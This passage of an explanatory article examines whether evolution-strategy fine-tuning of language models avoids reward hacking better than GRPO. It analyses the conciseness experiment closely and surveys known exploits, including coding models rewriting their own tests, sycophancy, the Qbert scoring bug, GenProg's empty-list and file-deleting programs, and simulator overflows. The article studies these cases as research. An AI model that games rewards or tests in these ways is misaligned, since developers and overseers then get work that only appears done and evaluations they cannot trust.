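# Whether evolution-strategy fine-tuning of language models resists reward hacking

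## Two ways to train a language model on a reward, and what reward hacking is

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of optimization methods that add random noise to copies of a system's parameters, score the copies, and move the parameters toward the copies that scored well. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades researchers applied it only to fairly small systems. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to train language models with billions of parameters and found that it could compete with the standard training methods. They also found that in a test on short answers, a standard method called GRPO sometimes earned a high score by producing nonsense, while ES did not. Earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the training is called reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is inherently less prone to it.

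A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Billions of numbers called weights determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large amount of text. Any further training is called fine-tuning, and the base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question.

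In fine-tuning on a reward, the model responds to a prompt, a scoring function gives the response a numerical score, and training changes the weights to raise the average score. The model is not shown a response to copy. The score can come from a reward model that predicts human preferences, a fixed rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, or another language model acting as a judge (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

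Suppose a developer wants short, correct answers and writes down the shortest correct answer to each training question. The reward is minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's response and that answer. Qiu and colleagues used this reward. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the stored answer is "Red", so a three-character response scores 0, the maximum, and a 23-character response scores −20. The score alone does not show which of the model's billions of weights to change, or in which direction. GRPO and ES get that information in different ways.

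### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model, then adjust its weights to make the better-rewarded responses more probable. They compute the adjustments using backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the output.

A step starts with a group of responses to one prompt. The responses differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose the four responses are "Red", "#~%", "A primary color is red." and "Red is a primary color." Their rewards are 0, 0, −20 and −20.

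GRPO then normalizes the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Here the mean is −10 and the standard deviation is 10, so the rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are z-scores, the number of standard deviations each reward lies above or below the mean. A response therefore counts as good only in comparison with other responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason people often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

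Backpropagation then updates the weights. In the basic version, every token in a response gets the z-score of the whole response, and the update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The objective multiplies each z-score by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved in the favored direction past a band around 1, moving it further does not increase the objective, which discourages large changes to the model from any one group. In the example, "#~%" gets the same score as "Red" because the reward depends only on length.

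A developer can also subtract a KL penalty from the objective. The penalty, weighted by β, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the base model. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with rule-based rewards often omits the penalty because it slows training and may not improve the result.

### One step of ES

GRPO puts its randomness into the choice of tokens. ES puts it into the weights. Write θ for the list of all the weights. One iteration of the version that Qiu and colleagues used runs as follows:

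1. Draw N lists of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N, each as long as θ, with every entry from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each list, build a perturbed model with weights θ + σε_n, where the noise scale σ sets the size of the disturbance.
3. Let each perturbed model answer the training prompts, and record its reward R_n.
4. Convert the N rewards to z-scores Z_n, exactly as above.
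5. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α(1/N)ΣZ_n ε_n, where α is the learning rate.

A toy model with two weights shows the arithmetic. Let θ = (2, −1), σ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and N = 4, and suppose the draws and rewards come out like this:

| Noise ε | Perturbed weights | Reward | z-score Z | Z × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | (2.10, −0.95) | −13 | +1.4 | (1.4, 0.7) |
| (−0.5, 1.0) | (1.95, −0.90) | −19 | +0.2 | (−0.1, 0.2) |
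| (0.5, −1.5) | (2.05, −1.15) | −21 | −0.2 | (−0.1, 0.3) |
| (−1.0, 0.5) | (1.90, −0.95) | −27 | −1.4 | (1.4, −0.7) |

The mean reward is −20 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the z-scores. The last column adds up to (2.6, 0.5). Dividing by 4 gives (0.65, 0.125), and multiplying by α gives a step of (0.0325, 0.00625), so the new weights are (2.0325, −0.99375). The first weight rises more because the best perturbation raised it and the worst lowered it. Those two perturbations moved the second weight by the same amount, so their contributions cancel, and its small rise comes from the middle pair. The update uses no backpropagation. With enough samples, the step increases the smoothed objective, which is the average reward over noisy copies of the model, rather than the reward of the unperturbed model alone.

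With a real model, the list has billions of entries. Several design choices in the large-model version are relevant to reward hacking. This version adds noise to all the weights, whereas earlier attempts with language models mostly added it to one layer or a small add-on module. The population size N is only 30, while earlier ES work used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights or fewer. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open puzzle why so few samples are enough.

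The perturbed models use greedy decoding, which means they always choose the most probable next token, so each model gives one fixed answer to a prompt. Any difference in score between two perturbed models therefore comes from their weights and not from luck in sampling. Greedy decoding also means that if every perturbed model gives a response a 1% probability, that response will normally never appear during ES training, whereas GRPO will sample it about once in a hundred tries.

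ES also needs only one score for a whole response, as does basic GRPO. GRPO then copies that score to every token, while ES never has to divide the credit among tokens. The ES runs had no KL penalty, so their updates did not use the base model except as a starting point.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, point out that population size in ES and group size in GRPO play similar roles, since each is the number of samples used to estimate the direction of one update. Qiu and colleagues set both to 30 for their short-answer comparison, so that the two methods generated the same number of responses per prompt. However, GRPO ranks responses to the same prompt against each other, while ES ranks whole models by their overall reward.

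### Proxy rewards, exploits and reward hacking

The developer in the example wants short, correct answers, but the reward measures only length. A proxy reward is a score that training maximizes in place of what the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or damages the intended task, and an exploit is a particular behavior that does this.

The response "#~%" is an exploit. Strictly speaking, so is answering "9" to "How many days are in a week?", since that answer is wrong but has the perfect length. A string of symbols is easy to spot, but a wrong answer of the right length looks like an ordinary mistake, so a count of exploits that includes only strings of symbols may be too low.

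Exploits in larger systems tend to be subtler than either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that, during reinforcement learning and without any prompting, began rewriting the tests meant to check their code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey many more exploits in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, including padding answers and agreeing with whatever the user believes. They note that a large model that hacks its reward learns to look good under evaluation without doing what the evaluation was meant to test, and that this rarely looks like a total breakdown.

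Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of possible behaviors in opposite order. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its proxy reward counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1.

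They also proved that hackability is close to unavoidable. If every possible behavior is allowed, including randomized ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward can't guide training. But the definition deliberately leaves out how training moves through the possible behaviors. It establishes that some change in behavior would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that this does not settle whether the behavior training arrives at is good or bad. The choice of training method could therefore matter, since one method may find an exploit that another misses under the same reward.

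### Telling reward hacking apart from other damage

Training can harm a model in ways that have nothing to do with a faulty reward, and some of the evidence about ES concerns harm of that sort. Take the short-answer reward again, and suppose that the base model had earlier training in translating into Spanish. Fine-tuning could end in any of these states:

| Outcome | Typical response to "Name one primary color" | Proxy reward | Intended task | Other abilities |
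|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | "Red" | high | done | intact |
| Reward hacking | "#~%" | high | failed | perhaps intact |
| Forgetting | "Red" | high | done | can no longer translate into Spanish |
| Loss of general ability | "Red" | high | done | worse on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning |
| Training collapse | the same word over and over, without end | low | failed | usually damaged |

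Nonsense output is therefore an exploit if it scores well, but a sign that training has broken down if it scores badly. A loss of other skills does not imply hacking, although both can happen in the same run. Researchers often use "forgetting" for both the loss of an earlier skill and a general decline, but one can happen without the other.

A model trained with ES has shown forgetting with no sign of reward hacking. Abdi and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an equation that hits a target. The reward went mainly to correct equations, so a high score meant the model was solving the puzzles. With ES, the Countdown score was near its maximum after about 200 iterations. As training continued, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, kept falling, to about 10% below its best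 value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a different model on four tasks in a row and also tested its general abilities. With ES, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, however, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. These results count against any claim that ES generally preserves a model's other abilities, but they are not direct evidence about whether ES finds exploits.

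### KL divergence as a warning sign

Reading thousands of responses in search of exploits is slow, so researchers often watch a number instead. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's. For each response, take the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. Then average these logarithms over the responses that the fine-tuned model gives:

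KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the fine-tuned model and Q the base model. The result is zero if the two agree completely and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Imagine that only three responses to the color question are possible, and compare three fine-tuned models with the base model:

| | Base model | Short answers | Mostly nonsense | Some nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
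| "Red" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| "A primary color is red." | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| "#~%" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average proxy reward | −15.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −11.0 |
| KL from base (nats) | 0 | 1.16 | 3.82 | 0.78 |

For the model with short answers the sum is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.79) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01), or 1.354 − 0.196 + 0, which is about 1.16. The model that produces mostly nonsense earns exactly the same reward, but its KL divergence is more than three times as large, because the base model hardly ever wrote "#~%". (Real models have far too many possible responses to add up, so Qiu and colleagues estimate the sum from samples, as *DeepSeekMath* did.)

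That gap is why a large KL divergence is a warning sign. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalizes this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some base model. When a model behaves very differently from the base model, nobody has checked whether a high score still means good work. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the behavior where there is some reason to trust the proxy.

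But KL divergence does not measure hacking. In the table, the model that writes nonsense 30% of the time has a lower value than the model that does what the developer wanted. Training that goes well can also produce large values. Hoy and colleagues found that both methods raised accuracy in chemistry, and that one stage of training on chemistry questions moved the model by 1.42 nats under ES and 1.31 under GRPO.

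In theory the failure can be extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. They proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in real usefulness. It only has to give responses whose scores are inflated enough to raise the average, even if it gives them too rarely to change the KL divergence much. The two open reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. The short-answer reward cannot go above 0, so this extreme case does not apply to it, but the milder failure in the table still does.

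Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence only as a proxy for how much of the base model's behavior survives. Abdi and colleagues found that the HellaSwag score fell as KL divergence rose under ES, but they found no connection between the two under GRPO. A low KL divergence after ES training is therefore some reassurance, but someone still has to read the model's answers.

### The question

Given the same faulty reward, does ES end in an exploit less often than a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, and if so, why? Answering this requires repeated runs, because both methods are random and a single clean run could be luck. It also requires a way to identify exploits that doesn't rely on the proxy reward. The comparison should account for how high each method pushed the proxy reward and whether the policy-gradient runs had a KL penalty. The reason for any difference matters because a longer run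 could still produce exploits if ES avoids them only by optimizing less hard, whereas the protection could last however long the run if noise in the weights steers training away from them.

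## The conciseness experiment and what it shows

Qiu and colleagues call their short-answer test the conciseness task, and their claim about reward hacking rests on it. They first published it in September 2025 and kept it in a revised version of February 2026, which added mathematics and puzzles. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion weights. Two questions served for training and eight others for testing:

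| Use | Prompt | Stored answer | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Solve: 3 + 5 = | 8 | 1 |
| Training | If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, can penguins fly | No | 2 |
| Test | What is the capital of France? | Paris | 5 |
| Test | Calculate: 12 × 7 = | 84 | 2 |
| Test | Is the statement "All cats are mammals" true or false? | True | 4 |
| Test | What comes next in the sequence: 2, 4, 6, 8, ? | 10 | 2 |
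| Test | Translate "Hello" to Spanish: | Hola | 4 |
| Test | What is 15% of 200? | 30 | 2 |
| Test | Name one primary color: | Red | 3 |
| Test | How many days are in a week? | 7 | 1 |

The reward is minus the difference in characters between the model's answer and a stored answer, so only the stored answer's length matters. For example, if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins can fly, but the stored answer to that question is "No". A model that answers "Yes" loses a point only because "Yes" is one character longer.

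### The set-up

Every ES run had a population size of 30 and lasted 1,000 iterations. Qiu and colleagues tried noise scales σ of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015, and set the learning rate α to half of σ. The GRPO runs also lasted 1,000 iterations, with a group size of 30 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. For the KL penalty weight β, they tried 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for a total of 12 ES runs and 44 GRPO runs, and saved the model every 200 iterations. They also ran GRPO at lower learning rates.

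To test a model, they sampled 20 responses to each of the eight test questions and averaged the reward and the KL divergence over all 160. ES training uses greedy decoding, so the test of an ES model also includes responses that were never scored during training.

To estimate the KL divergence, they divided each token's probability under the base model by its probability under the fine-tuned model to get a ratio r, then computed r − ln r − 1. Averaged over many tokens sampled from the fine-tuned model, this approaches the KL divergence. If the fine-tuned model gives a token a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 20%, r is 0.22 and the estimate is 0.73. If the base model gives it only 1%, as it might for a nonsense symbol, the estimate is 3.51.

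### Rewards, KL divergence and hacking

Qiu and colleagues report rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match in length and 0 is a miss of 2,000 characters. Subtracting a reward from 1 and multiplying by 2,000 gives the miss in characters, so a reward of 0.919 is a miss of 162 characters. Their main table includes only settings with an average reward above 0.85.

| Setting | Reward | Average miss (characters) | KL divergence | Hacking seen |
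|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs, left out of the averages |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs, left out of the averages |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
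| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. ES was far more consistent than GRPO, with standard deviations of 8 to 16 characters against 76 to 124. The GRPO averages are noisy enough that β = 0.0278 presumably fell below the cut-off, since it is missing from the table even though settings on either side of it are included.

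The only hacking occurred in some GRPO runs with β at 0 or 0.01, where the model wrote short strings of nonsense symbols instead of words. Qiu and colleagues saw none in any ES run. They suggest that noise in the weights steers ES away from fragile hacked solutions, and that sampling token by token gives GRPO more chances to find a symbol that gets rewarded.

They also plotted the saved models by reward and KL divergence and drew a Pareto frontier for each method. A model is on the frontier if no other model from the same method has both a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. The ES frontier lies above and to the left of the GRPO frontier, so for a given KL divergence the best ES models earned more reward. In the table, ES with σ = 0.0015 also has a higher average reward and a lower average KL divergence than all four GRPO settings. With σ = 0.001, its reward is slightly below that of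 the best GRPO setting, but its KL divergence is less than a fifth as large.

GRPO could also get a high reward without visible hacking. With β = 0.0167 it reached 0.911, only 16 characters short of the best ES setting, and Qiu and colleagues report no hacking in any of the 36 main GRPO runs with β at that value or higher. They argue that the best β probably depends on the problem and takes a lot of searching to find, whereas ES needed no penalty. This is a practical advantage, since a developer who doesn't yet know about an exploit has no obvious way to tell whether β is large enough. But the experiment gives no sign that ES hacks less than GRPO with a suitable penalty.

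### The runs missing from the averages

Qiu and colleagues point out that ES avoided hacking even though its average reward was comparable to that of GRPO with β at 0 and 0.01. However, those GRPO averages exclude the runs that hacked. The paper does not report the rewards of those runs, which could be much higher. A model that answered every test question with a single "#" would miss by 1.9 characters on average and earn a reward of 0.999, compared with an average of 0.919 for the best ES setting.

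This matters because hacking may begin only once the reward is high enough. If the hacked GRPO runs ended near 0.999, no ES run was tested at the reward where the hacking occurred. If they ended near 0.9, the comparison is much fairer to GRPO and the ES result is more impressive. The reward curves of the hacked runs would show where they ended, and would be especially useful if they showed the reward at which the first symbols appeared.

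The omission also makes the KL figures hard to interpret. A KL penalty should keep the model closer to the base model, yet the table's average KL divergence is 0.861 without a penalty (β = 0) and 1.591 with β = 0.0167. One likely reason is that the hacked runs had large KL divergences, so leaving them out lowered the average for β = 0. Another is chance, since the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8 across at most four runs.

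The GRPO runs that had no penalty and didn't hack ended up about as far from the base model as the ES runs at σ = 0.0015 (0.861 against 0.813, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs). ES kept the model much closer only at σ = 0.001, where it also earned less reward. So the ES runs with higher reward did not avoid hacking by barely changing the model's behavior.

### What an average miss of 162 characters means

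The stored answers to the test questions average 2.9 characters, and a response can be at most five characters too short, so nearly all of the average length error must come from responses that are too long. Under the best ES setting, the average response was about 165 characters, or roughly two sentences.

Yet when Qiu and colleagues plotted the rewards of individual responses, the ES curves peaked near 1. The two facts are compatible, partly because the scale is coarse. The response "A primary color is red." misses the target length by 20 characters and still scores 0.99, so a peak very close to 1 can include full sentences. The average is also sensitive to a few very long responses. If nine responses in ten miss by 5 characters and the tenth misses by 1,575, the average miss is 162. It is also 162 if the model hits the target length on seven of the eight test questions and always writes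 1,296 characters too many on the other, perhaps by working out 15% of 200 step by step.

Greedy decoding in training could produce a pattern like this. Suppose a model's most probable answer is "Red", but it gives a long explanation one time in ten when sampled. It would get full marks in training and a much lower score in a test with sampled responses. Comparing the lengths of greedy and sampled responses for each question would show whether this happened.

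The four ES runs with σ = 0.0015 had an average reward of 0.919 and a standard deviation of 0.008. None of four numbers can lie more than about 1.73 standard deviations from their average, so no run can have scored above about 0.933, which is a miss of 134 characters. So none of these models had learned to answer everything with a short string, whether of symbols or of words. This supports the report that ES did not hack in the way some GRPO runs did, without relying on anyone's reading of the responses. But every one of these ES runs also stopped well short of the maximum reward, and the scores do not rule out nonsense on one or two of the eight questions.

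### Nonsense and correct answers earn the same reward

A finding of no reward hacking should mean that the short answers were correct, but Qiu and colleagues do not report how many were. They write that KL divergence "correlates strongly" with how well the model answers questions, but give no figures for that correlation or for accuracy on this task. They also say that GRPO without a KL penalty produced incorrect answers, but not how many.

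Checking the responses for correctness would have been easy, since each model gave 160 test responses and every question has a stored answer. It would also have caught wrong answers of the right length, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of France. On the question about colors, the wrong answer "Pig" earns one point more than "Blue", which is correct.

A more fundamental limit is that nonsense of the right length earns no more reward than a correct short answer, so a model loses no reward by answering correctly. The experiment therefore tests which of several equally rewarded solutions a training method reaches, not whether the method would resist an exploit that earned more than correct answers.

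Suppose a bug in the scoring program added 50 points to any response containing "#". The best model that didn't exploit the bug would score 0, and the best model that did would score about 50. Training that keeps raising the reward would then tend to push the model toward using "#". We can't predict from the conciseness results what ES would do in this case. The correct short answers in that experiment were also more likely from the start. When asked for the capital of France, a capable base model already gives "Paris" a reasonable probability and a string of symbols almost none. Any method biased toward solutions near the base model would therefore tend to find the correct answer first.

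A tendency to favor honest solutions over exploits that earn the same reward would still be useful, since many proxy rewards give full marks to a proper solution. For example, a program that sorts a list and one that merely stores the expected outputs can both pass every test, and a developer would want the training method that tends to produce the first. This tendency no longer helps when the task is too hard for the model, because an honest attempt then fails the tests and the exploit earns more reward. The ten questions in the conciseness task are so easy that this never happens.

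### How much twelve clean runs can show

Suppose that each ES run has a probability p of ending in a hack, independently of the others. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the four runs at a single noise scale, the bound is 53%. Even if ES hacked in half of all runs, four runs in a row would be clean about 6% of the time. For all 12 ES runs together, the bound is 22%.

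Pooling the 12 runs favors ES because it treats the three noise scales as equally likely to produce hacking. The setting with σ = 0.0005 is missing from the main table, so it presumably stayed below a reward of 0.85. A run that hardly raises the reward is weak evidence about hacking at high reward. The eight runs in the table give an upper bound of 31% on the hacking rate. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 runs, all without hacking. These figures apply only to this model, this reward and these two training questions, regardless of the number of seeds.

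The number of hacked GRPO runs matters for the separate question of whether ES and GRPO differ. Qiu and colleagues write only that GRPO "sometimes" hacked, but their table reports standard deviations above zero, which require at least two runs. If they used only the four seeds they describe, one or two of the four runs must have hacked at β = 0, and likewise at β = 0.01.

ES had no KL penalty, so the natural comparison is with GRPO at β = 0. If the training method made no difference, a single hacked run among these 16 would be a GRPO run 25% of the time, and two hacked runs would both be GRPO runs 5% of the time. Adding the four GRPO runs with β = 0.01 gives two to four hacked runs out of 20. The chance that all of them would be GRPO runs is then 15% if there were two and 1.4% if there were four. The evidence for a difference could be weak or fairly strong, depending on how many runs were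 hacked, which the paper does not report. If the four mild ES runs do not belong in the comparison, the evidence is somewhat weaker in either case.

### Replication and outside discussion

The blog post *Evolution Strategies with LoRA* (2025) repeats the ES half of the experiment with the same questions and reward. It mainly covers LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, but it also includes ES runs on all the weights. These runs used a population of 30, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and a single random seed.

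One run that trained all the weights ended with an average test reward of −161 after 1,000 iterations. In a later run, the reward on the two training questions improved to about −80 while the test reward fell from −190 to −360, which the post attributes to overfitting. These results fit poorly with the original experiment, in which scores varied very little between runs and Qiu and colleagues concluded that two training examples were enough. The comparison is loose, however, because the blog post cut off every response at 100 tokens, which limits how badly a long answer can score. The post includes no GRPO runs and does not report whether the answers were correct or whether any were nonsense. It therefore partly tests how well ES learns to be brief but does not test whether ES resists reward hacking.

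According to the LessWrong post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, ES did produce "a couple of examples" of hacking in the original experiment, though far fewer than reinforcement learning, whereas Qiu and colleagues report none. The post is not strong evidence against them, because it describes the reward as depending only on the length of the response, when it depends on the difference in length from the stored answer. Several commenters doubted that ES would hack less in general. One proposed testing this directly by adding noise of various sizes to a hacked model's weights and seeing how quickly the reward falls.

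The paper by Qiu and colleagues passed peer review at ICML 2026, and its abstract there still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the strengths of ES. The conference page shows no reviews, so it is unclear whether the reviewers questioned the missing runs or the lack of accuracy figures. The code is public, so anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the runs and read the responses.

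### From nonsense symbols to ethical guardrails

The claims made for ES now go beyond the experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails, the behavior that developers train into a model before releasing it, such as refusing to help with crimes. Losing these guardrails is a serious concern because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

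The conciseness experiment did not measure guardrails, since none of its ten questions gives the model anything to refuse. It supports the claim that ES preserves more of the base model's good behavior only indirectly, by showing that ES models stayed closer to the base model in KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues measured that divergence on questions about days of the week and the capital of France. A model can answer those questions almost as it did before and still respond very differently to a request for help with a crime. Abdi and colleagues also observed forgetting under ES, which is another reason not to assume that abilities and habits outside the training task survive.

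Cognizant AI Lab, where Qiu works, has also stated the hacking result broadly. Its *Evolution Strategies vs Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "no observable reward hacking" among the signs that the method is reliable, and names safety alignment as a possible use. A later announcement, *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), presents reduced susceptibility to reward hacking as an advantage that ES retains on harder tasks. These were mathematics problems, Sudoku and visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. In the mathematics runs, the reward was 1 for an answer that matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. A nonsense answer is unlikely to score well under such a reward, so a lack of hacking there would be only weak evidence that ES resists it.

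Researchers at the same laboratory have since applied ES directly to guardrails. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) started from VibeThinker-3B, a small model that other developers had trained for reasoning. They rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones helpfully, and another language model judged the responses. After training on only 30 prompts, the model gave fewer unsafe responses and kept most of its ability in mathematics.

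This shows that ES can strengthen guardrails when the training objective rewards them. The claim by Qiu and colleagues is about training on something else, where the reward does not depend on refusals and so does nothing to preserve the guardrails. Latif and colleagues also added a term to each update that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. The conciseness runs had no such term. Latif and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO, but they used eight responses per prompt and a KL penalty, and they note that they have no comparison that isolates the effect of the training method.

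## Cases where evolutionary search exploited a faulty reward

Qiu and colleagues conclude that ES was less prone to reward hacking in the conciseness task. But evolutionary methods can still hack rewards. Researchers have known of cases since the 1990s, and one of them used ES itself.

### A bug in Qbert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used ES to train neural networks to play eight Atari games, with the game score as the reward. In one of them, Qbert, the player hops between platforms, avoids enemies and moves to a new level after completing the current one.

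The networks had about 1.7 million weights, which started out random. In each iteration, Chrabaszcz and colleagues made 798 noisy copies of the current network and let each copy play one game, always taking the action it rated highest. They then moved the network's weights toward those of the 50 best-scoring copies, with higher-scoring copies counting for more. They did three 10-hour training runs per game, each on 400 processors.

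One of the three Qbert runs found a bug. The trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points by the time limit without the game moving on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way.

They tested each trained network on 30 games that began with different numbers of idle steps. They also trained networks with their own copy of an ES algorithm from OpenAI, which uses the noise from every copy and not just the best ones, much like the version for language models. The average Qbert scores were:

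| | Best run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES using the best 50 copies | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's version of ES | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The network that found the bug triggered it in only 8 of its 30 test games, so its average combines eight scores near a million with 22 much lower ones. The other five averages are too low to include even one score near a million. Three runs are too few to estimate how often ES finds the bug, because one success in three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. The three clean runs with OpenAI's version are also too few to show that it is safer.

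Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second odd strategy in Qbert. The player waits for an enemy to come close and then jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. In their account, the player loses a life but earns enough points to gain a new one, so the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, instead say that a known bug stops the game from counting the lost life. In both accounts, the score keeps rising while the player makes no progress through the levels.

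Lehman and colleagues report a previous record of around 24,000 points for a trained Qbert player, so ES found an exploit that other training methods had apparently missed. This doesn't show that ES is more prone to hacking, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not train a policy-gradient method under the same conditions. They also did not cap rewards, as some reinforcement learning work does, and a cap reduces the influence of a huge bonus on training.

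### Falling creatures, empty lists and a perfect landing

The Qbert bug is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions by researchers. Many of the others involve genetic algorithms, which, unlike ES, keep a population of separate candidates, copy the ones that score well, and randomly change the copies. Three of these cases show how varied the exploits can be.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control systems of simulated creatures together. The reward was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped the creatures would walk or crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

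GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, and its reward is the number of tests a program passes. When researchers applied it to a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the reward depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted those files, after which the scoring code gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others in the population.

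Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a reward that favored low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. The evolved software produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded a gentle landing, though a real one would have been a disaster.

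We can't estimate how common reward hacking is from these anecdotes, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and published the best ones. They say that a mismatch between the intended goal and the reward is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers. They suggest one reason is that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task; for example, falling over takes much less coordination than walking.

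### Why the update rule matters

A genetic algorithm can copy a successful candidate almost unchanged, so a single exploit found by chance can spread through the population. ES updates one set of weights by combining the noise added to many copies of it, so a copy that finds an exploit moves the weights only part of the way toward its own.

In the version of ES that found the Qbert bug, the best of the 798 copies moves the weights about 8% of the way toward itself in each update. The distance depends only on rank, so it is the same whether that copy leads by one point or by a million. In the conciseness runs, the distance depends on the z-score of the reward. If one of the 30 perturbed models finds an exploit worth far more than anything else, and the other 29 all earn the same reward, its z-score is √29, or about 5.4. The learning rate is half the noise scale, so that model moves the weights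 0.5 × 5.4/30, or about 9% of the way, toward itself.

The two versions would thus respond about equally strongly to a rare and very profitable exploit. In both cases, one discovery is usually not enough, and the search has to keep finding the exploit in later iterations or the exploit has to lie close to the current weights. This happened in Qbert, but the noise in the weights might still make it less likely for some exploits than for others.

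### Evolving a language model's answers

Evolutionary search can also modify text while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared such a method with reinforcement learning. They built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules and a scoring system, and asked a model for plans that would score well, without mentioning loopholes. In 32 of the settings, the rules came from real regulations with later amendments removed, so the researchers could check whether a plan used a loophole that regulators had since closed.

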